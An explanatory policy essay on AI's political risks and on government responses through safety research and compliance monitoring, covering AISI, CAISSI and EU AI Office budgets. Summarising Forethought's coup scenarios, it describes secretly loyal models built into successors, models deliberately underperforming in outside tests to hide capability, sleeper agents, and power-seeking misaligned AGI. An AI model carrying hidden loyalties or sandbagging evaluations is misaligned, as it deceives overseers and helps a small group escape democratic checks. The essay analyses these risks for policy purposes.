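# Safety research and compliance monitoring as government responses to the political risks of AI

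## Political risks of AI and the two government responses

The political risk of artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI changes who holds power, or how people win and limit power, in ways that citizens have not authorised. For example, a president might replace officials who could refuse an unlawful order with software that carries it out. The definition excludes a party that drafts its leaflets with a chatbot and then wins an election, because voters still choose between parties they can see. Most of the worry is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few organisations can afford to build.

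Two recurring government responses are to fund safety research and to build up compliance monitoring. Safety research measures what AI systems can and will do, and works on making them behave as intended. Compliance monitoring gathers and checks information on whether developers, users of AI or states follow the rules that bind them. Neither obviously addresses the political risks of AI. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) sorts the catastrophic risks of AI into chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power by strong actors, and loss of control to rogue AI systems. Concentration of power is the political risk among these, and testing whether a model can help a terrorist make a pathogen reveals very little about it.

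### Four kinds of political risk

Concentration of power is covered first because the other kinds of political risk often contribute to it. It means that a few people, who need not be politicians, gain control over decisions that used to need the cooperation of many. If a government runs its benefits, tax and licensing offices on one company's model, it comes to depend on that company, which gains power over public decisions that no voter gave it. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) describes this kind of dependence as a way for private firms to capture democratic institutions.

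AI can be used to manipulate public opinion and elections by influencing voters directly. Sahoo and Chhawacharia describe a possible campaign in which bots run surveys, infer people's political preferences from conversation, build a profile of each voter and send each one tailored propaganda. Manipulation can also target the procedures of direct democracy. David Altman writes in an essay collected in the Journal of Democracy's *Safeguarding Democracy for the AI Era* that advocacy groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives and gather signatures. A later section covers experiments on how well such persuasion works.

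Surveillance and repression target people who oppose those in power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that governments often leave legal powers mostly unused because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would remove that shortage. A tax authority that now has the staff to audit only a few hundred people closely could audit every donor to an opposition party without any new law.

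The remaining kind is instability between states. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Such an attack strains relations if a foreign government is behind it, or if ministers only suspect one. Arms competition causes instability more slowly, as each side hurries autonomous weapons into service because it expects the other to.

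Sahoo and Chhawacharia instead list seven categories of risk to democracy, including discrimination that shuts communities out of public life and the loss of civic agency when people leave their judgement to automated systems. They have no category for conflict between states. The four-way division used here is based on who bears the harm (other institutions, voters, dissenters, other countries). Its obvious weakness is that one plot can involve all four. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a head of state wins landslides with targeted messaging, monitors the population, selectively takes opponents to court, and then stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power to claim emergency powers.

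### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the most detailed account of concentrated power in the same work. They start from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to process paperwork and workers to turn up, and that any of these people can refuse. They argue that mature democracies rarely see military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

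They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. It can also control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. They estimate that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each working around the clock. They then describe three ways in which the need for other people disappears.

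The plainest political risk of AI is a workforce loyal to one leader, meaning that the AI systems put that person's orders above the law and everyone else's orders. This can happen without anyone intending a coup at the outset. In one military scenario, officials buy robot soldiers during a period of tension with a rival power. The developer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority, and in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders. Soldiers and civil servants can then no longer block such orders by refusing them. Strikes later lose their effect too, because a ruler with AI workers can ignore people who stop working.

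This route assumes that AI can do these jobs without people and that armies and ministries hand the jobs over. It also requires a political failure, because somebody has to approve the command structure. The authors expect the law and public scrutiny to discourage this, but they fear that crises will weaken the scrutiny. They also fear that "correct" behaviour is hard to specify in any case, such as what a military system should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal.

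A secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition built into a model to advance one person's or group's interests, is harder to see. The authors think the head of an AI company is the most likely beneficiary. In their scenario, the chief executive first replaces engineers with AI systems that obey him. He then orders those systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which designs its successors with the same loyalty. Eventually a defence ministry buys one of these models, tests it carefully, and finds nothing. Replacing the engineers removes an existing check. Tampering with a prominent model currently takes a great deal of technical work, so several people would probably notice, and any one of them could report it.

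This case requires stronger assumptions. AI has to automate most of AI research, so that no human is watching the work, and hiding a loyalty has to stay easier than finding one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that the second condition may fail, because detection methods will also improve. They worry that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or may not get enough access to the model's internals and training data. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Writing in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar called the deception that developers could then train into models "basic and easy to discover".

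Exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities is a risk even if no government has put AI in charge of anything. People can still hold one another back if everyone has AI with superhuman skill in strategy and hacking, but a small group that alone has such AI can break into the state's military systems or design and build its own weapons in secret. Today, building a private army takes many people and a long time, so someone notices. Exclusive access removes both that visibility and the check that comes from rivals having comparable strength.

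This requires a few people to hold a large lead for an extended period. The paper gives three reasons to expect such a lead: rising training costs, AI that speeds up its own development, and governments that merge national efforts into one project for security. Executives or officials within a project could then reserve access for themselves and deny it to their staff. A single dominant project makes the danger much worse, but the paper argues that the risk would still be serious with several rival companies.

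The three routes also reinforce one another. Obedient AI inside a company is well suited to building secret loyalties into models. A model with such a loyalty could deliberately underperform in outside tests, hiding how far ahead its owner was. Government testing might therefore produce a reassuring result for a dangerous model.

The argument that AI could enable a coup rests on reasoning, invented scenarios and the history of coups. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. This history shows that a plotter need not control a whole army, but not that AI will be able to replace those battalions. The authors said that every route depended on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. That premise will become outdated sooner than their others. Governments can act now on the institutional premises (who approves a command structure, who may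 inspect a company's training data) without guessing when such AI will arrive.

### How experts rank the risks

Experts in AI policy worry about concentrated power, but the best-known figures come from very few people. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a policy Delphi on European AI governance. In a policy Delphi, researchers question a panel over several rounds to map disagreement, whereas a classic Delphi seeks consensus. The researchers invited 203 experts in April 2024, and 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 answered the second, including 12 who answered both.

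The question about risks to democratic societies appeared only in the first round. Each of the 22 respondents could pick up to three items from a list of eight.

| Risk on the list | Respondents choosing it (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Concentration of power to AI companies | 12 (55%) |
| Disinformation, filter bubbles and electoral microtargeting | 10 (46%) |
| Fairness, biases and discrimination | 9 (41%) |
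| Job displacement, unemployment and inequality | 7 (32%) |
| Erosion of citizens' knowledge and epistemic agency | 7 (32%) |
| Privacy and surveillance | 5 (23%) |
| Safety and security of advanced AI systems | 5 (23%) |
| Opaque and non-transparent AI systems | 4 (18%) |

Only two people separated first and second place, so a slightly different panel could easily have reversed the order. The second round did not repeat the question, so respondents could not reconsider after seeing the results. The option referred to concentration of power "to AI companies", so the 55% covers market dominance and lobbying as much as anything Forethought describes, and excludes a head of state who captures the army. The list had no item for conflict between states, but a separate question asked the panel to rank seven emerging issues. "Intensified geopolitical competition" ranked in the lower half, behind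 AI infrastructure, concentrated power, the need for global governance and the safety of advanced models.

The panel's makeup may also have favoured regulation, as the researchers themselves warn. Its first round had eight academics, seven people from NGOs and think tanks, five EU policymakers and two people from industry. All of them answered in the spring of 2024, long before the current models were released. The survey is a useful guide to what concerned European policy specialists then, but it has almost no value as a measure of how likely each danger is.

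In the second round, the panel strongly backed tougher antitrust enforcement and public digital infrastructure as answers to concentrated power in the AI industry. The median response to making frontier safety the main focus of international cooperation was "disagree". One respondent from a think tank or NGO had written in the first round that "the safety perspective on its own is insufficient", and called concentrations of power the major risk. This is a fair challenge to the idea that safety research and monitoring are the natural response to political risks.

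### What the two responses consist of

Both responses start from the fact that developers know far more about their models than the government or the public does. Safety research narrows this gap by finding out how models behave and developing ways to check their behaviour. Its basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of a model's abilities or behaviour. Searching models for secret loyalties would also be safety research, and Forethought calls for more of it. According to the Straits Times, Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

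Compliance monitoring has more parts than safety research. A law may first use a compute threshold, the amount of computation used in training above which legal duties apply, to decide which developers it covers. Those developers may then have to publish a safety framework that sets out which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a limit. In an audit, someone independent checks a developer's models, records or claims against a standard. If the audit finds a suspected breach, enforcement follows, with legal steps that range from a request for information to a fine or a ban. The equivalent between countries, or between companies that have made a deal, is verification, which means checking that the other side is keeping the agreement without relying on its word. The G20 deal on AI that Burnham hopes for in 2027 would immediately raise the problem of verification.

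The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep that law workable as the technology changes, and 12 of 18 respondents gave the highest rating to enforcement resources for the AI Office and national authorities.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government research body that tests frontier models before and after release, studies safeguards and funds outside research. It has been part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, since the reorganisation set out in *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026). One of its research areas, how AI could influence people's views and reduce their autonomy, is directly relevant to manipulation. Most of the others concern cyberattacks, safeguards and control of the models.

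The American counterpart is CAISSI, a unit of the Commerce Department that was called CAISI until 2026, when the administration replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. CAISSI's remit includes searching for backdoors and other covert behaviour, which is close to searching for secret loyalties, but this part of the remit covers systems from adversary countries. Forethought sees the greatest risk of secret loyalties in the leadership of AI developers, and CAISSI needs the consent of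 American developers to test their models under its agreements.

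## The case for public safety research and state monitoring

People who want governments to fund safety research and monitor AI developers usually start from general arguments about markets and rules, which would apply about as well to medicines or aircraft. Written out as premises, with a final step that connects them to political risk, the case runs as follows:

1. Knowing what AI systems will do, and how to make them behave as intended, benefits everyone, including people who paid nothing for the knowledge.
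2. A company captures only part of that benefit, so it buys less safety research than society needs.
3. A company that studies its own products has reason to avoid, or keep quiet about, findings that would hurt sales.
4. Governments should therefore pay for the research that companies leave undone.
5. A rule that nobody checks rewards whoever breaks it, because obeying costs money.
6. Developers know far more about their models than governments do, and governments cannot judge what they cannot see.
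7. Governments should therefore build their own capacity to monitor AI development.
8. Such research and monitoring make it harder for people to use AI to seize power, manipulate voters or repress opponents.

Someone could accept the first seven and still reject the last, and without it the argument is about some other danger.

### Why Bengio wants more than regulation

In the Journal of Democracy essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023), a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, called for regulation, research on making AI safe, and research on countermeasures against AI that is already dangerous.

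He expected strict, well-enforced regulation to reduce the danger considerably but not eliminate it. Some countries will have weak rules or none. Companies and armed forces may skimp on safety because they are competing. Terrorists and organised criminals will deliberately ignore the rules, and other people will break them through carelessness. Regulators may also act too late or demand the wrong things, since nobody is sure how best to evaluate and reduce catastrophic risks.

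Safety research mostly helps with that last problem. For the rest, Bengio wanted a "Plan B" of defensive AI systems that could hold off attacks by "rogue AI", such as millions of coordinated computer viruses, or an army of AI "trolls" that study people online and then talk them into new political opinions. He used "rogue AI" to mean a powerful AI that tries to carry out harmful goals, whether or not a human intended the harm, so the term would include an AI that works for an aspiring dictator.

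Bengio also treated democracy as a safety measure. He argued that rulers whom nobody can contradict tend to be overconfident and care first about staying in power, so they are more likely to make unsafe decisions about powerful AI. He warned that some AI regulation could harm democracy, because licensing rules that let only a few laboratories work on the most dangerous systems would give a great deal of power to whoever controls those laboratories.

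Bengio's countermeasures are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety research benefits everyone. He wanted laboratories to keep much of the defensive work secret, because publishing it would help attackers, and he wanted the defensive AI to be smarter than whatever it had to fight. A laboratory with secret AI more capable than everyone else's comes close to having the exclusive access that Forethought fears. Bengio recognized this problem and proposed spreading the work across independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies.

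He is less convincing when he appeals to the stakes, writing that even "the tiniest probability" of a major catastrophe is unacceptable. That standard would justify almost any spending that might help, and a finance ministry could not use it to choose between defensive AI, model testing and more judges.

### Which safety research companies neglect

AI companies fund safety research, but they may fund too little of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, gives the standard economic reason to expect a shortfall. A company has less reason to pay to prevent harm when that harm falls on third parties, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source.

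Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works through a related problem with a game between one company that provides a model and several competing firms that use it. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms add safety training for their own purposes and finally compete for customers. Before fees, each firm's cost per unit of output is

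*c* = *a* + *b*/*N*^*β*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *N* is the effective amount of safety data behind the firm's version, *b* is the penalty for imperfect training, and *β* sets how quickly extra data reduce that penalty. The provider's training lowers *c* for every firm, but the provider may do too little of it because it earns only through the fees, and bargaining leaves part of the gain with the firms. The firms generally do more training than would maximise the industry's total profit, since each one gains when its own costs fall below its rivals'.

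If that is right, the shortfall is at the company that builds the AI model, which is also where Forethought expects secret loyalties to originate. But Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as toxic replies and bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophic risks by design. Accidents matter in that model because they cost firms money. A secret loyalty that stays hidden until a coup costs customers nothing before then, so the market probably gives developers even less reason to look for one.

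Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that companies have worked hard to refine established methods, such as training models on human ratings of their answers. They have less reason to fund exploratory research, which costs a lot at the outset and produces ideas that rivals can copy, and Trout considers public grants essential for this work. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority, but the survey measured opinion and can't show which projects went unfunded.

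*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Strauss and colleagues classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. Such research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', but the companies concentrated on alignment (getting a model to behave as intended) and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words associated with particular risks, three of which bear on politics. The counts are adjusted for shared authorship, and the percentages are shares of all generative AI papers from each group.

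| Topic of the search | University papers (of 3,578) | Company papers (of 1,527) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |

Companies devoted a much smaller share of their papers to misinformation than universities did, but universities devoted no larger a share to persuasion or auditing. Commercial incentives therefore can't fully explain why these topics are neglected. If a government simply gave academics more money for "AI safety", they might continue to neglect them, so it would have to name the political topics it wants studied.

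The counts are rough. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and the search terms did not include surveillance, hidden loyalties or concentration of power. Companies may also have studied persuasion without publishing the results.

That last possibility is the conflict of interest in the third premise. Strauss and colleagues argue that a company's detailed logs can reveal manipulation or bias and so become evidence in a future lawsuit, which makes it rational to keep them private. Bengio argues that an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses, which is a problem for investors who want revenue. He also warned that governments that fund the research might try to use it against their domestic political opponents.

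More research would not help if companies ignored the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers from around the world agree, says that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent AI incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them. Market incentives alone had not been enough to prevent the incidents. These cases are an argument for rules and monitoring more than for grants, because nobody could make companies use what researchers already knew.

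### When an obedient model is the problem

If safety research succeeded completely, developers could make a model do exactly what its operator wants, which would also help a general planning a coup.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) develops this worry for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive ability. An AI is aligned, in the paper's narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned AGI might try to take power for itself, because power is useful for almost any goal it could have. Alignment removes that danger but makes it easier for someone to use an AGI to set up a dictatorship, since nobody can do so reliably unless the AGI follows instructions.

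They don't think this is a strict dilemma, because some ways of aligning AI would, in principle, not make misuse easier. But they argue that many current techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Their argument concerns systems that do not exist yet, and they say only that a milder version of the trade-off might apply to today's models. Unreliable models also can't be relied on to protect democracy, since a model that misreads its orders might frustrate a plotter or might fire on a crowd that he wanted it to spare.

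The political risks of a model depend on whom it obeys and which orders it refuses. Forethought recommends that developers add rules against assisting coups to the documents that describe how their models should behave. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) suggests that legislatures could ban officials from using AI systems that do badly on tests of refusing illegal orders. Both ideas need safety research to design the tests and to train models to refuse a powerful user without also refusing ordinary work. Methods for finding secret loyalties in models and measurements of how persuasive models are would also help.

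So the eighth premise is true of some safety research but not all of it. Research that only makes models more obedient can help whoever gives the orders. Even useful research has to be applied, and a company head who controls training can leave refusals out of it unless someone outside the company can detect the omission.

### What Whittlestone and Clark would measure

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build a permanent system for tracking AI. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic, an AI developer, so Clark was asking governments to monitor his own industry. They argued that governments learned about AI too slowly because they relied on convening experts occasionally. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and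 monitoring as repeating that measurement over time.

They wanted governments to measure how AI systems already in use behave, including whether the systems are biased, how well they cope with new conditions and what harm they do. They also wanted governments to anticipate what is coming by following research papers, scores on standard tests, and the computing power, data and money that go into new systems. Governments can also pick fields that matter to them, such as medical diagnosis or software that follows a pedestrian from one camera to the next, and track how mature the technology is.

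The case for continuous monitoring comes from facial recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from five companies and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM improved its system in response. The following year NIST, the American standards agency, tested more than a hundred systems and again found large differences between demographic groups. Both studies measured performance at a single point in time, but companies keep retraining their systems on new data, so a product that passes a test may fail it months later. Whittlestone and Clark therefore wanted a steady stream of results.

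They listed six uses for the information:

- checking whether deployed systems comply with regulation
- ranking products publicly, as energy labels do, so that companies compete to score well
- setting common standards for assessing a system's impact
- comparing a country's AI industry and research with those of other countries
- deciding which research to fund
- getting early warning of new risks and opportunities

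They recommended starting with small pilot projects that answer a question some ministry already has, because they feared that a measurement office would produce good data that no decision-maker used. One of the proposed pilots would track how much of the world's AI talent, data and computing power each organisation controls. For political risk, this may be the most valuable part of the proposal, because it could show whether anyone is gaining the lead that exclusive access requires.

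In a footnote to their 2021 proposal, Whittlestone and Clark imagined that governments would analyse commercially available products and seek no more information from a company than an ordinary customer could get. They made an exception for sharing confidential information about emerging security threats. With a customer's access, officials could test whether a public chatbot pushes voters towards one party, but they could not inspect training data for signs of a secret loyalty or examine models that a company has built but not released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirms that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. The sixth premise, that governments cannot judge what they cannot see, therefore supports much deeper access than the proposal asked for.

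The same report supports the fifth premise, that rule-breakers gain an advantage when no one checks compliance. A company that delays a release to run more tests risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, which suggests that companies don't always choose the cheapest option, but there is little evidence on how well such measures work in the long term. How much penalties affect companies' decisions depends on how likely a regulator is to catch a breach and how much the breach then costs.

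### Objections in principle

Critics of regulation say it locks in bad rules. Winter and Bullock, who favour some government oversight, take this seriously. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, changing the threshold would have required another bill.

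These are good reasons not to write detailed technical limits into statutes, but much weaker reasons not to fund research or collect information, since a regulator that knows more is less likely to set a foolish threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models count as "frontier" and update the definition regularly. They acknowledge the drawback that agencies answer to voters less directly than legislatures do.

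Another objection is that the risks are too speculative to justify public action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act on thin evidence may adopt useless or harmful policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed. The objection is much weaker against research and monitoring because they produce the missing evidence, and if the danger turns out to be small, governments will have lost mostly money.

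This reply works better for some political risks than for others. Researchers can run experiments on whether chatbots change votes, but not on how a coup would unfold. Testing might show that a model would obey an illegal order, but not whether anyone intends to give one or whether the courts and the army would stand in the way. Much of the uncertainty about concentrated power concerns institutions, and testing models will not resolve it.

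The remaining objection is that markets or liability would do the job better, but lawsuits have limits. A company can only pay damages up to what it owns, and victims may struggle to show which design choice hurt them or which of several firms was responsible. The threat of being sued does give companies a reason to be careful, without any official having to guess the right rule. Winter and Bullock agree that it is one of the main things discouraging companies from building harmful systems, and they want legislatures to improve liability law.

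Trout would fix part of this by requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. Insurers would then inspect their customers, set conditions for cover and pay for some safety research. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, although it did not fund the article. His model is American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, plant operators founded an institute that inspects plants, and the industry's mutual insurer uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout concedes that the operators already had liability insurance before the accident. He also stresses that federal regulators could revoke a plant's licence when pressure from other operators failed, so his model of private regulation had the backing of a strong public regulator.

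A more basic weakness of liability against political risk is that it relies on a court that can rule against the defendant. After a successful seizure of power, there may be no such court, and an insurer cannot usefully compensate a country for losing its constitution. Lawsuits could still deter lesser abuses, such as a company illegally selling voter profiles.

### Building capacity before deciding on restrictions

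Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while rapidly building the ability to regulate well later. Clark presented the idea in his newsletter, Import AI, as a third way between regulating and not regulating, and it has much in common with his own 2021 proposal.

The argument assumes that AI might bring about a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. It also assumes that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late.

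They conclude from this that governments should immediately test models, protect whistleblowers, hire experts, help companies guard their models against theft, and require developers to report to government. They believe these measures cost taxpayers money but barely slow innovation. They would spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on them, because they think even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is worth funding when the stakes are this high. Like Bengio's appeal to tiny probabilities, this reasoning gives no basis for ranking one measure above another. A better argument is that these particular measures are cheap. They estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

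They acknowledge that a government with new capacities may look for reasons to use them, so they want elected politicians to supervise the agencies. Another objection is that a government could use these capacities to entrench itself. They reply that some capacities are much more dangerous than others. They deliberately left wider emergency powers off their list, and they think it quite unlikely that skill at testing models would help a government oppress anyone. That seems right for testing, but less obviously right for every kind of monitoring, as a later section discusses.

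Postponing restrictions on AI works when a clear warning arrives before the harm does. A cyberattack or a failed bioweapon plot might provide one. But if a ministry replaces a few hundred officials with software every year, restrictions may never look urgent. If an AI system were secretly loyal to a small group, they would look urgent only after that group had taken power. Governments can sensibly postpone technical limits on models whose abilities they don't yet understand, but they have much less reason to postpone rules on who may command AI in the army, the police and the tax office.

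## Who pays for safety research and who carries it out

Governments that take Winter and Bullock's advice and build capacity first must decide who will do the work. They can employ scientists, give grants to universities and nonprofits, provide free computing time, or share the cost of a laboratory with companies. Researchers who study political risks rarely have both access and independence. Government institutes may see models before release, but they study what ministers want. Academics have more freedom to ask awkward questions but mostly work with models that anyone can obtain.

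### Government institutes

Britain's AISI has a much larger budget than its American counterpart. DSIT, the science ministry that ran AISI before the Cabinet Office took it over, planned to spend £66 million on it in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists as a single sum without specifying the period it covers. If AISI spent it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, its budget would rise to £100 million a year.

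This money is easy to confuse with the wider package around it, partly because the published totals differ. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put funding for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), gave £500 million for testing frontier models, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) has the most useful breakdown, with a total of about £600 million:

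| Purpose | £ million |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including a new laboratory | 165 |
| Cyber defence | 130 |
| AISI | 120 |
| Fund that invests in British AI companies | 60 |
| AI research and procurement contracts | 60 |
| Local AI work under regional mayors | 30 |
| Research on AI's economic effects | 23 |
| Chip design academy | 18 |
| Prize for AI solutions to policy problems | 15 |

AISI gets about a fifth of this funding. None of the money is set aside specifically for research on elections, surveillance or concentrated power, so AISI's share would have to cover most of that research.

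Ministers have a good deal of influence over what AISI studies and publishes. In November 2026 Burnham asked it to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks of AI. His office also promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. A prime minister could presumably also discourage publication.

AISI depends on developers for access to their unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to demand this access. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI went 17 days without early access, which was long enough for a developer to release a model.

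CAISI, the American unit, is much smaller than AISI. ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The AI news site Transformer, in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, put it at about $15 million for 2026, with AISI receiving almost six times as much. The higher figure includes part of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. The lower figure is a better guide for CAISI's planning because the loan runs out. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress compared the $10 million with the $1.85 billion that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, received as a whole. Transformer also reported that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff.

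The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* turned the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute into CAISI. Because no statute created CAISI, a later secretary could presumably rewrite its duties in the same way. Lutnick also told it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The same small office therefore tests American models and defends their makers' interests abroad, which makes it an unlikely place to study whether the head of an American company could misuse a model.

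CAISI's scientists also can't decide what to publish. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped them from publishing their assessments of models. That month Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) to let the research appear "to the extent possible", because open findings help companies and outside researchers find weaknesses. He noted that a presidential order of 2 June had set up a separate, classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Under that order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The good reasons for keeping instructions for a cyberattack secret don't obviously apply to a finding that a model flatters one party's voters, but an agency with a habit of secrecy may withhold both.

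The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers than AISI and CAISSI, but a small team to use them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in its evaluation unit in July 2026. Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand documents, carry out its own evaluations and request access to frontier models, with fines for non-compliance. Its staff can require things that AISI and CAISSI must negotiate for. But their job is to supervise companies under one law, so they will mostly investigate the risks that law lists.

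Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Canada's started with C$50 million over five years, according to the Canadian government's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Its budget of C$10 million a year is smaller even than CAISSI's, but it sensibly lets both the government and scientists choose research questions. The National Research Council, a government body, runs projects that the government directs, while CIFAR, a research charity, supports projects that scientists propose.

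### Grants and free computing time

Grants give researchers the most freedom. A public funder usually picks broad themes, and academics propose projects within them and publish what they find. A political scientist could use a grant to study how a serving government might abuse AI, a topic ministers are unlikely to assign to a government institute.

Public funding for AI research is large, but little of it is set aside for safety. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, its largest area of investment, according to an announcement on UKPOL. The money covers all kinds of AI research, and UKRI's strategy emphasises mathematics, computer science and engineering. Universities publish so little on persuasion or auditing that UKRI could spend the whole amount well by its own standards and still learn hardly anything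 about political risks.

Grants also come with no access to company models. An academic can test a public chatbot or take apart an open-weight model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, but needs a company's permission to look inside its commercial models or try unreleased ones. One way round this is to bring outsiders into a government institute. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers arrangements for guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits. The guests may get closer to the models, but they work on CAISI's projects and probably under its limits on publication.

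Government institutes can also award grants. AISI already funds some outside research, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against making it a research funder, because its technical staff are its scarcest resource and reading applications takes their time. They propose that it work with ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious long-term research, on one or two large programmes. One could develop technology for verifying agreements about AI, and another could develop a way to identify AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and trace what they do. AISI would help choose the research priorities and lend its technical staff. Both topics matter for political risk. Without a way to trace agents, for example, a state can't easily tell who sent one.

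Free computing time helps researchers who lack their own hardware. Britain is paying for a twentyfold expansion of its AI Research Resource, a pool of public computing power, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. It has also promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh that will be open to scientists at every British university, Out-Law News reported. The American equivalent, the National AI Research Resource, began as a pilot in 2024. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has defended it, arguing that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

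When scientists receive free computing, they normally choose their own research questions, and the committee that allocates the machines decides which projects can use them. They don't need any company's consent if they use open-weight models. For example, a university team could plant a secret loyalty in such a model and challenge another team to find it. This is probably the cheapest way to improve detection methods, though a method that finds a crude loyalty in a small model might miss a subtle one in a frontier model.

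### Laboratories that governments and companies fund together

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, shows how much a public laboratory can rely on companies. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Google DeepMind and the British start-up Basecamp Research will also contribute as partners.

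The two contributions are not really comparable, because the laboratory can spend cash on scientists, equipment or any company's model, but can spend a credit only with the company that issued it. A credit also costs that company less than its face value if the price of using the model includes a profit. The arrangement is still a good bargain for biosecurity, because the laboratory will use the models to look for pathogens and has no duty to judge the companies that make them.

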